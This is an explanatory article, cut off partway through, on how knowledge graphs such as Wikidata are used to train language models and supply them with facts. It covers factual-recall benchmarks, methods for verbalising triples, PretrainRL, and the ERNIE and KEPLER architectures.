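# Knowledge graphs as training data and a source of facts for language models

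## Knowledge graphs, language models and how factual knowledge is measured

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which entities (people, places, books, diseases) are nodes and the relations between them are labelled links. Search engines, recommendation services and question-answering programs have used such graphs for years. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, instead stores facts across numerical weights learned from text, and nobody can read them off as individual entries. Much research since the late 2010s has tried to combine the two, either by training models on a graph's contents or by letting them look up facts in the graph when answering a question.

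### Triples, and where graphs come from

The unit of a graph is the triple, one fact written as (subject, relation, object). Five triples already make a small graph:

- (Divine Comedy, author, Dante Alighieri)
- (Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence)
- (Florence, capital of, Tuscany)
- (Dante Alighieri, spouse, Gemma Donati)
- (Gemma Donati, father, Manetto Donati)

Because the triples share entities, a program can go from the Divine Comedy to Dante, from Dante to Florence and from Florence to Tuscany. It can then answer a question that no single triple answers, such as "Which region's capital is the birthplace of the Divine Comedy's author?" Researchers call this a multi-hop question. Each fact used is a hop, so this question has three. Researchers use the term verbalisation for turning triples into ordinary sentences, such as "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence".

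A bare triple doesn't record the circumstances in which a fact holds. For example, Florence was the capital of the Kingdom of Italy only from 1865 to 1871, but (Florence, capital of, Kingdom of Italy) leaves out the dates. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) explains that Wikidata, the large open graph hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, can represent the same claim as a direct triple or as a "statement node", to which editors attach qualifiers, such as start and end dates, and references to sources. Exporting only the direct triples leaves out the qualifiers and references.

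Wikidata is a curated graph that volunteers write and correct with the help of software bots. It opened in 2012 and in 2026 holds about 122 million entries. In early 2025 its entries carried some 1.65 billion statements. About a third of the entries are metadata for scholarly articles, so Wikidata's size is a poor guide to how much it records about people, places and works. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that the scholarly entries now form a graph separate from the main one. Another curated graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) from the US National Library of Medicine, covers medicine in depth but very little else. It links the names that different medical vocabularies use for one concept, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same node. It also records relations between concepts, such as which drug may treat which disease.

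Curated knowledge graphs can still be incomplete. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata's content, reports that few editors work across the whole site and that many items have only a handful of properties. Most of the evidence in the review concerns gender. Wikidata has far more male-dominated occupations than female-dominated ones, although one reviewed study concluded that Wikidata reflects the real-world imbalance while Wikipedia exaggerates it. The depth of entries also varies by country. Nwachukwu and colleagues scored entries for oil paintings on how fully they were described, and 48 percent of the Brazilian paintings but none of the French ones fell into a group of bare stubs. They caution that such gaps may partly reflect which sources are available to editors. Wikidata also contains duplicate entities and incorrectly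 modelled facts, and it has no formal schema fixed in advance. Because of the gaps in its content, a missing triple is weak evidence that the fact is false.

The alternative to curation is to have a language model read documents and write out a graph. This is quick, and it works on a company's private files or last week's news, but the model makes mistakes, and even a correct triple may drop the context that gave the original sentence its meaning. *GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the earliest record of the Easter Hare, which a professor of medicine made in south-west Germany in 1678. The person, place and year all belong to one event, and a triple's three slots cannot hold them all. *GRASP* instead stores atomic facts, which are short, self-contained sentences. Each makes a minimal statement that a reader can check against a passage of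 its source, and it need not fit a fixed list of relations.

Names are a difficulty for both kinds of graph. Florence is a city in Tuscany, another city in Alabama and a common first name, so a program that connects a text to a graph must first match each name to the right node, a task called entity linking. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) incidentally measured how much entity linking affects results in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They gave a triple-extracting program the Wikipedia sentences that stated the facts they were testing, then looked up those facts in the graph it produced. The graph returned the right object for 6.1 percent of the facts when the program matched names by exact spelling, and for 33.8 percent when a generous oracle settled the links.

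### How a language model comes to hold facts

Given a stretch of text, a language model of the usual kind assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the tokens that actually come next in the training texts more probable. If many documents mention that Dante was born in Florence, the model must give "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in" to predict those documents well. The context contains the subject and the relation, and the object is the likely continuation. As a working definition, Petroni and colleagues said that a model knows a triple if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the triple. They added that meeting this definition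 does not show understanding, since the model may only have learned which words tend to occur together.

Each mention of a fact in the training text pushes the model's weights a little further in the same direction. Many pages give Dante's birthplace, but very few name his father-in-law, so a model is likely to learn the father-in-law's name badly or not at all. Gemma and Manetto Donati are long-tail entities, which means that the training text rarely mentions them. The term refers to the shape of the distribution of mentions, in which a few entities get most of the mentions and a great many get almost none. The size of the model also limits how much it can store.

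A language model can learn facts at several stages of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and other collections. Continued pretraining keeps the same objective but uses new text, such as medical papers or sentences made from a graph. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage in which the model trains on examples of a task, such as questions paired with answers. In reinforcement learning, which developers often add at the end, a program scores the model's attempts and training favours those that score well. Any stage may use synthetic data, which is text written by a program or another model.

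A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches relevant passages or triples when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. If someone corrects a wrong triple in a graph, the next lookup is right, whereas a wrong fact in the weights stays until somebody trains the model again. But parametric knowledge can still affect a model's answers when it uses RAG. Jenkins and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from their own retrieval system by hand and found that one recurring cause was that the model overrode the retrieved passages with what it had memorised.

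### Tests of recall

A test of parametric knowledge has to run without retrieval, and its score depends a good deal on which facts the test makers choose to ask about.

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues built in 2019, turns triples into sentences with a gap. A sample item is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", with the answer Florence. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and the main score is the share of facts for which the right word comes first. BERT-large, a Google model of 2018 with 340 million parameters (adjustable weights), ranked Rome very slightly ahead of Florence, so this item counted as wrong. Over 41 Wikidata relations, BERT-large scored 32.3 percent. A baseline that ignores the subject and ranks words by how often they occur as objects of the relation scored 22.0 percent. Later researchers removed items that are easy to guess,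 for instance because a person's name hints at the answer. *CoLAKE* (2020), which presents a model trained on text and graph together, reports that BERT's score fell from 32.5 to 23.3 percent after this change.

LAMA also accepts only single-token answers and tries one wording per relation, so a model may fail because of the wording. Its creators regard the scores as a lower bound. LAMA dates from the period of fill-in-the-gap models and is of little use for judging current ones. It still matters because researchers who made early attempts to build graphs into models reported their gains on it.

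PopQA tests what language models know about long-tail subjects as well as popular ones. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced this set of about 14,000 questions, made from Wikidata triples of 16 relation types with one template for each type. One example is "Who was the director of Black?" (answer: Sanjay Leela Bhansali). Each question includes its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, so researchers can measure how accuracy changes with popularity. The largest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003, answered 35 percent of all questions correctly, but only 19 percent of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, answered 16 percent of the questions about those 4,000 subjects correctly. Larger models were more accurate mainly on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month.

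An older result on LAMA seems to contradict this. BERT-large did better the more often its training text mentioned the object of a fact, while mentions of the subject made no difference. Model size probably explains the discrepancy. In the PopQA study, the correlation between a subject's popularity and the model's accuracy was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and BERT-large is smaller still.

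PopQA's popularity buckets are its best feature, but they are based on page views, which only approximate how often training text mentions an entity. Answers for some relations can be guessed. A model can often infer a country from the sound of a name, and "red" is a good guess for any question about colour. PopQA accepts only the objects that Wikidata lists, so a correct answer that is missing from the graph is marked wrong. The question templates also give no context, so names can be ambiguous. "In what country is Pierre?" refers to the city in South Dakota, but one model that was given a passage about an American basketball player called Pierre answered "the United States" and was marked correct.

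*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short questions written by people, with no link to any knowledge graph. Each question, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno), has one answer that does not change over time. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third mark, which LAMA and PopQA lack, distinguishes an admission of ignorance from a hallucination, which is a fluent but false statement.

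The usual headline figure blurs that distinction again. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of C, the share of all questions answered correctly, and A, the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

F = 2CA / (C + A)

Two models from 2025 show the effect on the revised test described below. GPT-5 attempted 95 percent of the questions and was right on 53.8 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 4 attempted 36 percent and was right on 54.1 percent. Their answers were about equally reliable, yet their F-scores were 52.3 and 28.3. The share of questions answered incorrectly is a better measure of how often a model makes false statements.

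Wei and colleagues estimated from their own check that around 3 percent of SimpleQA's items are faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) documents further problems with the benchmark, in which 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded and a third of all answers were dates. The revised version keeps 1,000 questions, removes near-duplicates, reconciles conflicting sources and allows a margin on many numerical answers. A typical question is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). Gemini 2.5 Pro led in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6, but newer models have since replaced every system in that comparison.

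Both versions favor questions that models of their day got wrong, so a score of 55 does not mean that a model knows 55 percent of any particular body of facts. Neither version measures whether a model that is accurate in one-line answers stays accurate over a page of prose, a question Wei and colleagues leave open. Haas and colleagues report that a model scores nearly 100 percent once it can use tools such as web search, so both versions are useless for comparing ways of looking up facts.

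### A test of joining facts

Researchers have mostly compared retrieval methods on multi-hop questions, and for years they took them from *HotpotQA*. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected its roughly 113,000 questions by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that needed both. They deliberately avoided knowledge graphs, because a graph's fixed relations would have limited what people could ask, but they used the hyperlinks between articles to find suitable pairs. "Bridge" questions require identifying an intermediate entity. For example, one asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone singer who died shortly before his group's debut album appeared (Malfunkshun). Comparison questions ask about two entities, as in "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The model receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant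 ones in the "distractor" setting, and must find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles in the "full wiki" setting.

Many of the questions needed only one hop. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined 100 bridge questions in the distractor setting and judged that only 27 required combining facts. One question, for example, asked about an animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. A model that read each paragraph in isolation performed nearly as well as the best systems of the time. It did much worse when it had to search all of Wikipedia, so the full-wiki setting is the more demanding test, but some of the shortcuts come from the questions themselves and remain in that setting.

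The larger problem now is that models can answer many of the questions from memory. Jenkins and colleagues, who describe HotpotQA as increasingly seen as near-solved, gave its questions to Gemini 3 Flash without any passages, and 39.5 percent of the answers matched the reference exactly. On MuSiQue, a later set of multi-hop questions with tighter controls against shortcuts, 17.8 percent did. One round of ordinary retrieval raised the HotpotQA score to 57.2 percent. A retrieval method's contribution is only what it adds to the score without passages, so a HotpotQA result is hard to interpret without that baseline.

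### Five positions and four disputes

Researchers disagree about how to use knowledge graphs to improve language models. Some rewrite the graph's triples as sentences and add them to the training text. Others think this loses the links between facts, so they build the graph's structure into the model or its training objective. A third group extracts a graph from documents and uses it to plan a larger and more varied body of training text. A fourth focuses less on single facts than on the paths between them, which it turns into reasoning exercises and rewards. A fifth thinks that facts should stay in the graph, where people can inspect and correct them, and that the model should look them up.

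These camps disagree on four questions. The first is how many facts a model can store through training, and what resources that takes. The second is whether a model that improves after training on text made with a graph would have improved as much on the same amount of text made without one. The third is whether retrieval from a graph works better than ordinary search. The fourth is whether a model trained on the sentence "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence" can use the fact, by naming Dante when someone asks for a poet from Florence and inferring that he was born in Tuscany, or can only repeat the sentence.

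## The case for rewriting a graph's facts as training text

Developers can add a graph's facts to the training text as sentences without changing the model or the training objective. *Position* (2026), an essay on what graphs can do for language models, describes the most direct way to make a model more knowledgeable as adding the desired facts to its pretraining data.

The main argument is that rewriting a graph as text can give rare facts as much coverage as common ones. Ordinary text mentions Dante's birthplace far more often than his father-in-law, but a graph stores each fact as one triple, so a program that verbalises every triple once mentions both equally often. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, add that ordinary text covers only part of what people know and often states facts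 less explicitly than triples do. They also list reduced toxicity as a benefit but did not test it.

A graph can supply only what its editors have entered, however, so text made from Wikidata's sparse entries will be sparse too.

### TEKGEN and the KELM corpus

Agarwal and colleagues were the first to verbalise all of English Wikidata. The graph had about 1,500 kinds of relation, and existing datasets of carefully matched triples and sentences, such as WebNLG, covered only a small part of these. The team therefore collected examples from Wikipedia to train its own verbaliser, TEKGEN.

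For each entity, a program searched every sentence in the opening section of its Wikipedia article for the objects of that entity's triples, under any of their listed names. It replaced pronouns with the entity's name when needed and recognised dates and quantities in several formats. It did not check whether the sentence expressed the relation, because people phrase relations in too many ways. Instead, the team relied on the opening section being about the article's subject, so a sentence there that mentioned both Dante and Florence would probably be about how they are connected. Of 45.6 million triples, 16.1 million matched at least one sentence. This gave 8 million training examples, which covered 663 of the 1,522 relations.

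The program also kept some of the qualifiers that bare triples leave out. It turned each into an extra triple, so a footballer's membership of a club came with its start and end dates. For example, the finished system wrote that a player called Edu "played for Tigres UANL between 1978 and 1983".

Next, the team fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model that turns one text into another, for 5,000 steps on the matched examples. These were noisy because a Wikipedia sentence usually contains more information than the triples matched to it. For example, the triples for the wrestler Neff Maiava gave his dates and occupation, but the sentence also called him American Samoan. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the average TEKGEN example contains 0.84 entities and 0.92 relations that its triples do not support.

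A verbaliser trained on such examples learns to add details that are not in the triples. When the team gave it only Maiava's dates of birth and death, it wrote that he was "an Albanian actor". Another 500 steps of training on WebNLG, whose sentences contain exactly the facts in their triples, reduced this tendency. Human raters scored the output from 1 to 5 for how well it preserved the meaning. Training on the Wikipedia examples alone gave 2.73 (from a single rater), WebNLG alone gave 3.97, and the two in sequence gave 4.36.

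The verbaliser had mostly trained on several triples at a time, so the team expected it to invent details if given only one. Another program therefore divided the graph into groups of up to five triples with the same subject, with each triple in only one group. It picked the first triple at random, then added the one whose relation had most often appeared in the same Wikipedia sentence as the relation before it. A date of birth, for example, would tend to be followed by a date of death.

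Finally, a BERT model scored every generated sentence on whether it conveyed the full meaning of its triples and nothing else. The team had trained this model on about 2,400 examples, most of them with human ratings, and its scores correlated at 0.73 with the ratings of examples left out of its training. They discarded only the lowest-scoring 1 percent of sentences, which removed the worst failures but left most of the smaller ones.

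The resulting KELM corpus has about 18 million sentences and 286 million words, roughly 14 percent of English Wikipedia's word count at the time. It covers only direct relations. If X has a child Y and Y has a child Z, it has no sentence identifying Z as X's grandchild.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the corpus with REALM, a model that searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to fill in a blank or answer a question. They varied the collection and measured accuracy on LAMA and two question sets, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and WebQuestions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

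| Documents REALM could search | LAMA, births and deaths | LAMA, Wikidata relations | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 67.4 | 68.2 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| KELM only | 62.8 | 57.8 | 22.6 | 41.2 |
| Wikipedia and raw triples | 76.3 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 42.9 |
| Wikipedia and KELM | 80.3 | 69.1 | 41.5 | 43.9 |

Adding KELM to Wikipedia improved results on every test, most of all on questions about births and deaths, which Wikidata records very systematically. But raw triples alone accounted for 9 of the 13 points gained on those questions and 1.4 of the 2.6 points gained on Natural Questions, and turning them into sentences added the rest. The gain on Natural Questions also depends on the baseline. The REALM paper reported 40.4 percent with Wikipedia alone, but Agarwal and colleagues could reproduce only 38.8 percent.

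Despite the paper's title, these results provide little evidence about whether a model can learn the facts. REALM learned to predict words from news articles and used KELM as material to look up. The experiment shows that text made from a graph is a useful addition to a search collection, but it did not test whether the same text improves a model's parametric knowledge.

### Triples or sentences in the weights

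Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *SKILL* and also examined whether verbalisation was necessary. They continued pretraining T5 models with about 250 million, 800 million and 11 billion parameters. Half of the new text came from C4, a large collection of web pages, to preserve the models' general language ability. The other half was either 35.7 million bare Wikidata triples or the KELM sentences made from the same version of the graph.

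The exercise was to fill in a missing subject or object. From the triples a model might see "Pulp Fiction, award received," followed by a gap, and from KELM a sentence about Quentin Tarantino winning the missing award in 1994. The answer in both cases is the Palme d'Or. Afterwards Moiseev and colleagues fine-tuned each model on question sets and tested it without retrieval. For the largest model, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

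| Question set | No further pretraining | Web text only | Web text and triples | Web text and KELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| WikiHop | 24.8 | 22.2 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| Natural Questions | 32.3 | 31.1 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

Bare triples did at least as well as sentences on all four sets. With the smaller models, neither format was consistently better. These results weaken the case for an elaborate verbaliser, at least when the model is later fine-tuned on questions, which trains it to use its stored facts in answers. Triples are also much easier to produce for a new graph.

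The gains are small and depend on where the questions came from. WikiHop's questions were generated from Wikidata, and FreebaseQA's were matched to Freebase, an older graph whose contents mostly moved to Wikidata. Moiseev and colleagues found no significant improvement on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which people compiled independently of Wikidata. They do report improvements on the questions they selected from these two sets because a Wikidata triple seemed able to answer them. For the largest model, the gain over no further pretraining was about 1 point on the selected TriviaQA questions and less than 1 on the selected Natural Questions.

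It is unclear from the control how much the graph contributed. The models trained on web text alone saw as much web text as the others but none of the additional material, so they trained for half as many steps. The extra web text also made the largest model worse, which makes the gain from triples look larger by comparison. Moiseev and colleagues report that the benefit of triples grows with model size, but they measure it against this control. Measured against the original models, the gain on FreebaseQA was 0.8 points for the smallest model, 2.4 for the middle one and 2.2 for the largest.

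A second experiment used a graph small enough for the model to memorise. WikiMovies has about 135,000 triples, and the 800-million-parameter model was trained on each one about 380 times. Its accuracy on one-hop questions, such as "What films does Paresh Rawal appear in?", rose from 24.5 to 71.5 percent. On two-hop questions, such as who directed the films that Laura Kerr wrote, it rose only from 32.7 to 33.6 percent, and on three-hop questions from 42.3 to 43.4 percent. The model had memorised a large share of the triples but barely improved at joining them. Moiseev and colleagues suggest that training on isolated triples does not convey how the facts connect.

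### All of Wikidata without a verbaliser

A more recent project converts far more of Wikidata with far less processing. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or public-domain text for pretraining. The team, led by the French company Pleias, worked with Wikimedia Deutschland to convert all of Wikidata in its roughly 300 languages by replacing the codes for entities and relations with their names. For example, one fact about a composer becomes "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary".

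The Wikidata part has 30 million documents and 68 billion tokens, about 3.4 percent of the whole collection. It has about 80 times as many words as KELM, though much of it repeats the same facts in different languages. Each entry lists its available translations one after another, in the hope that a model will learn which names refer to the same thing.

Since no model writes the text, none can add an invented detail such as an Albanian actor. But the trained model still has to work out some of the meaning. For instance, "Decius child Hostilian" could mean that either man was the other's father, and a reader has to know how Wikidata uses "child" to tell that Hostilian was the son. The SKILL results suggest that a model can learn from such text, but they come from T5 models, which were trained to fill gaps in text rather than to predict the next token.

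Nobody has published a measurement of how the Wikidata text affects a model trained on Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues trained two models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and tested them on grammar, on choosing the right ending for a story and on judging causes and effects. None of these tests measures recall of facts, and they did not train a comparison model without the Wikidata text. In a statement published by Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's data service for large users, Pleias's chief executive says that a structured dataset from Wikimedia brought significant improvements in the last phase of training. The chief executive gives no figures and does not say that the dataset was the Wikidata text.

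### How accurately models verbalise triples

For anyone who wants full sentences, verbalisers have improved a good deal since TEKGEN. *WDV* (Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl, 2022) illustrates the earlier standard. It used a small T5 model, fine-tuned on WebNLG, to write sentences for 7,600 Wikidata triples on 20 topics, from airports to chemical compounds. Crowd workers then checked about 1,400 of the sentences. For almost 93 percent of these, a majority of the workers judged that the sentence conveyed the same information as the triple. The model sometimes swapped subject and object. From the triple (Decius, child, Hostilian) it wrote "Decius is a child of Hostilian", and two in five of the workers who checked this sentence accepted it.

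Priyanka and colleagues compared a fine-tuned T5-large with four recent models that received only instructions and three examples: GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4, Granite 4.2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Two other language models judged whether the texts were faithful to their triples. On one version of WebNLG, whose test items have one to seven triples, the judges found errors in 12 to 18 percent of T5-large's outputs, depending on the judge, and in 2 to 10 percent of the recent models' outputs. The recent models expressed about 99 percent of the triples, against about 96 percent for T5-large. Errors became more common as the number of triples grew. By the stricter judge's count, T5-large's error rate rose from 8 percent on graphs of one or two triples to 26 percent on graphs of four or more, a steeper rise than for the recent models.

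The automatic judges missed most errors of one important kind, plausible additions that the triples did not support. When Priyanka and colleagues checked the outputs for 110 graphs by hand, they found twelve such additions across both systems, only one of which the judges had caught. They found a problem of some kind in 14 texts by T5-large and 9 by Nemotron, a difference that could be due to chance. T5-large mostly misspelt names or got relations wrong, while all nine of Nemotron's faults were unsupported additions. On the full test set, the judges did flag some cases in which a model overstated a relation, for example by writing "official language" where the triple only had "language".

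Unsupported additions may matter more in training text than in other uses. A misspelt name is noise, but a plausible addition looks exactly like a fact from the graph once it is in the corpus, and a judge that misses eleven out of twelve additions is a poor filter. However, the hand check was small, covering one recent model, and one person made the initial annotations.

Supporters expect most of the benefit to come from facts about rare entities, so the quality of sentences about them matters particularly. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) had six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters turn Wikidata triples into English, Italian and Spanish sentences. The sentences about rare entities were usually slightly less similar in meaning to human-written ones than the sentences about well-known entities were. In English, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.61 on rare entities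 and 0.65 on well-known ones. Measures that count shared words showed no such pattern and sometimes gave rare entities higher scores. Sentences about famous subjects can also be wrong. One Italian sentence described Karl Marx as apathetic towards citizenship instead of stateless, because the two Italian words are similar.

A model's own knowledge can also interfere with the rewriting. *OMNIA* (2026), which describes a method for filling gaps in knowledge graphs, reports an experiment with 500 candidate triples, some of which might be false. When the prompt only asked for a sentence, the model changed the meaning of 8 percent of them. Telling the model to express the triple as it stood, whether or not it was valid, eliminated these changes. This easy fix matters for a graph that holds facts the verbaliser was not trained on or has learned incorrectly.

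### Making room for rare facts

Even accurate sentences may not be enough to teach a model a rare fact. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *PretrainRL* that models fail to learn such facts partly because frequent facts of the same type crowd them out. Suppose a training corpus contains "brand A's shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "brand B's shoes are blue". A model can predict most of these sentences by learning that "red" follows "shoes are", without using the brand.

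Liu and colleagues put this in terms of two triples with the same relation p, (s₁, p, o₁) and (s₂, p, o₂), which occur ξ₁ and ξ₂ times. Training favours a high value of

ξ₁ P(o₁ | s₁, p) + ξ₂ P(o₂ | s₂, p)

If ξ₁ is hundreds of times larger than ξ₂, the second term contributes very little. The model can then ignore the subject and learn P(o | p), the probability of an object given only the relation. As a result, the model outputs the frequent object o₁ for both subjects.

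This is a simplification, because the actual training objective sums the logarithms of probabilities. That penalises a near-zero probability for the truth very heavily, so a model with enough capacity and exposure should still learn the rare fact. But the LAMA baseline that ignored the subject showed that the shortcut does work on some real facts.

PretrainRL is meant to make frequent false answers less probable and the true answer more probable, so it must first identify the false answers the model is likely to give. Liu and colleagues do this by questioning the model and using beam search, which builds several answers in parallel. At each token, it extends every partial answer and keeps only the most probable ones, then returns a ranked list of complete answers. When they asked what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th of 50, with a probability of about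 6 × 10⁻³³.

After removing the correct answers, the researchers count which objects the model produces most often for each type of question and keep the top 20. For every training question, they draw five false answers at random from that list and pair each with the true one. For example, one pair for "What is the capital of Arno?", which refers to a French department of Napoleon's time, consists of the true answer, Florence, and a false one, Rome. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, reached 37.7 percent accuracy on PopQA when the false answers came from the model itself, but only 24.8 percent when they came from the most popular answers in the dataset.

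The training loss has two parts. The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that people normally use to teach a model which of two responses they prefer. For a question x with the true answer o⁺ and a false answer o⁻, it is

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(o⁺ | x) / π₀(o⁺ | x)] − β log [π(o⁻ | x) / π₀(o⁻ | x)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's increases from its starting value.

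A model can also achieve that by making the false answer less likely and leaving the true one where it was, at 10⁻³³ for example. Liu and colleagues therefore add L_CT, the ordinary text-prediction loss on the question followed by its true answer, with a weight λ:

L = L_DPO + λ L_CT

Both parts are necessary. With DPO alone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on PopQA fell from 13.05 to 9.67 percent. With text prediction alone, which amounts to ordinary continued pretraining, it rose to 29.97 percent, and with both it reached 37.69 percent. The results for the other models, again in percent, were:

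| Model | At the start | Continued pretraining | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05 | 29.97 | 37.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32 | 38.53 | 48.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.41 | not reported | 63.44 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.66 | 13.40 | 50.16 |

The name PretrainRL is somewhat misleading. The method starts from models that are already pretrained, and unlike the usual kind of reinforcement learning, it doesn't use a program to score new attempts during training.

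More importantly, the models were tested on facts they had seen in training. Liu and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from PopQA, repeated the remaining 12,500 or so three times to make the training set, and then tested the models on PopQA. They report no held-out questions. The questions were also worded the same way in training and testing, because both used PopQA's one template per relation.

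The scores therefore measure what share of a list of facts a model can reproduce after training on them in the same form. They do not show that PretrainRL makes a model more accurate about anything else, and they do not support the paper's comparison with larger commercial models, which had not had the same training. The low scores are also notable. Qwen3-4B had seen every question with its answer and still got more than 60 percent of them wrong, while GPT-3 davinci-003, a much larger model from 2022, had answered 35 percent of PopQA correctly without any such training.

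The comparison with continued pretraining is fairer because both methods used the same facts, and PretrainRL did better with every model tested. The size of its advantage is uncertain, though, because all methods used the same training settings, which clearly did not suit continued pretraining in every case. Continued pretraining made Llama3-8B worse, and on a second set of Wikidata questions it left the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at 31.5 percent, below the 4-billion-parameter model's 37.4 percent. Better settings might have narrowed PretrainRL's lead. Repeating each fact more often might also have helped continued pretraining, although too much repetition does damage.

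Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline in overall performance after this training, but Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 percent on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 percent on school mathematics problems. Its score on a harder mathematics test rose from 14.5 to 17.2 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning did far more harm, leaving the model below 1 percent on both mathematics tests.

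## The case for building a graph's structure into the model

When Moiseev and colleagues trained a model on isolated triples, it barely improved at joining them. Researchers who want to build the graph's structure into the model would expect this, because each triple becomes a separate training example. A model can learn to complete the sentences made from (Divine Comedy, author, Dante Alighieri) and (Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence) without connecting them, even though the two facts share a node in the graph. These researchers therefore train on the links themselves, either by giving the model the graph in numerical form or by making it predict links as well as words.

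Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, expect that training a model to predict missing links in a graph will help it with multi-step reasoning. It could learn, for example, that the husband of someone's mother is probably that person's father. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, argue instead that a graph helps a model understand what it reads. Their example is a sentence about Bob Dylan, who wrote "Blowin' in the Wind" in 1962 and *Chronicles: Volume One* in 2004. To a model that does not recognise the titles, the two halves of the sentence look alike. A graph records that the first title is a song and the second a book, which shows that Dylan is a songwriter in the first half and an author in the second.

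The next three systems date from 2019 to 2022 and are now of historical interest. All three extend text encoders such as BERT, which process a whole passage at once and turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Other layers use these vectors to fill a gap or choose a label, but text encoders do not write text.

### ERNIE: entity vectors alongside word vectors

A graph embedding gives every entity and relation in a graph its own vector. A program adjusts the vectors until simple arithmetic on them reproduces the graph's links. Zhang and colleagues applied one such method, TransE, to a part of Wikidata with 5 million entities and 24 million triples. They then fixed the entity vectors and built a model, ERNIE, that could take them as input. (Baidu used the same name for an unrelated model that year.)

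ERNIE starts from the smaller version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. An entity linker connects each passage to Wikidata. Six ordinary layers process the words, and six more combine words with entities. If a token with vector w begins the name of an entity with vector e, each of these later layers computes

h = g(W₁w + W₂e + b)

where W₁, W₂ and b are learned weights and g is a fixed non-linear function. From h the layer computes a new vector for the token and another for the entity, so each now contains information from the other.

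Pretraining on Wikipedia kept BERT's training tasks and added one about entities. The new task hid 15 percent of the matches between names and entities, and the model had to choose the right entity from those in the passage. For another 5 percent, it substituted a random entity to train the model to correct the entity linker's mistakes.

### KEPLER: a second loss for the graph

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, did without both the linker and the extra layers. Their model is RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that trained on more text, and it computes an entity's vector by reading the opening section of the entity's Wikipedia article. In the main version, only the relations have stored vectors. Training uses TransE's score for a triple with subject s, relation r and object o:

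d(s, r, o) = ‖s + r − o‖₁

This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of s + r and those of o. It should be small for a true triple, which means that adding the relation's vector r to the subject's vector s should give a point close to the object's vector o.

Suppose the vectors had two dimensions instead of 768, with Dante at (1, 2), "place of birth" as the step (3, −1), Florence at (4, 2) and Rome at (2, 2). Dante plus the step gives (4, 1). The distance to Florence is |4 − 4| + |1 − 2| = 1, and the distance to Rome is |4 − 2| + |1 − 2| = 3. The true triple scores better, but Rome is still rather close. The loss compares the true triple with a false one, made by swapping in a random subject or object:

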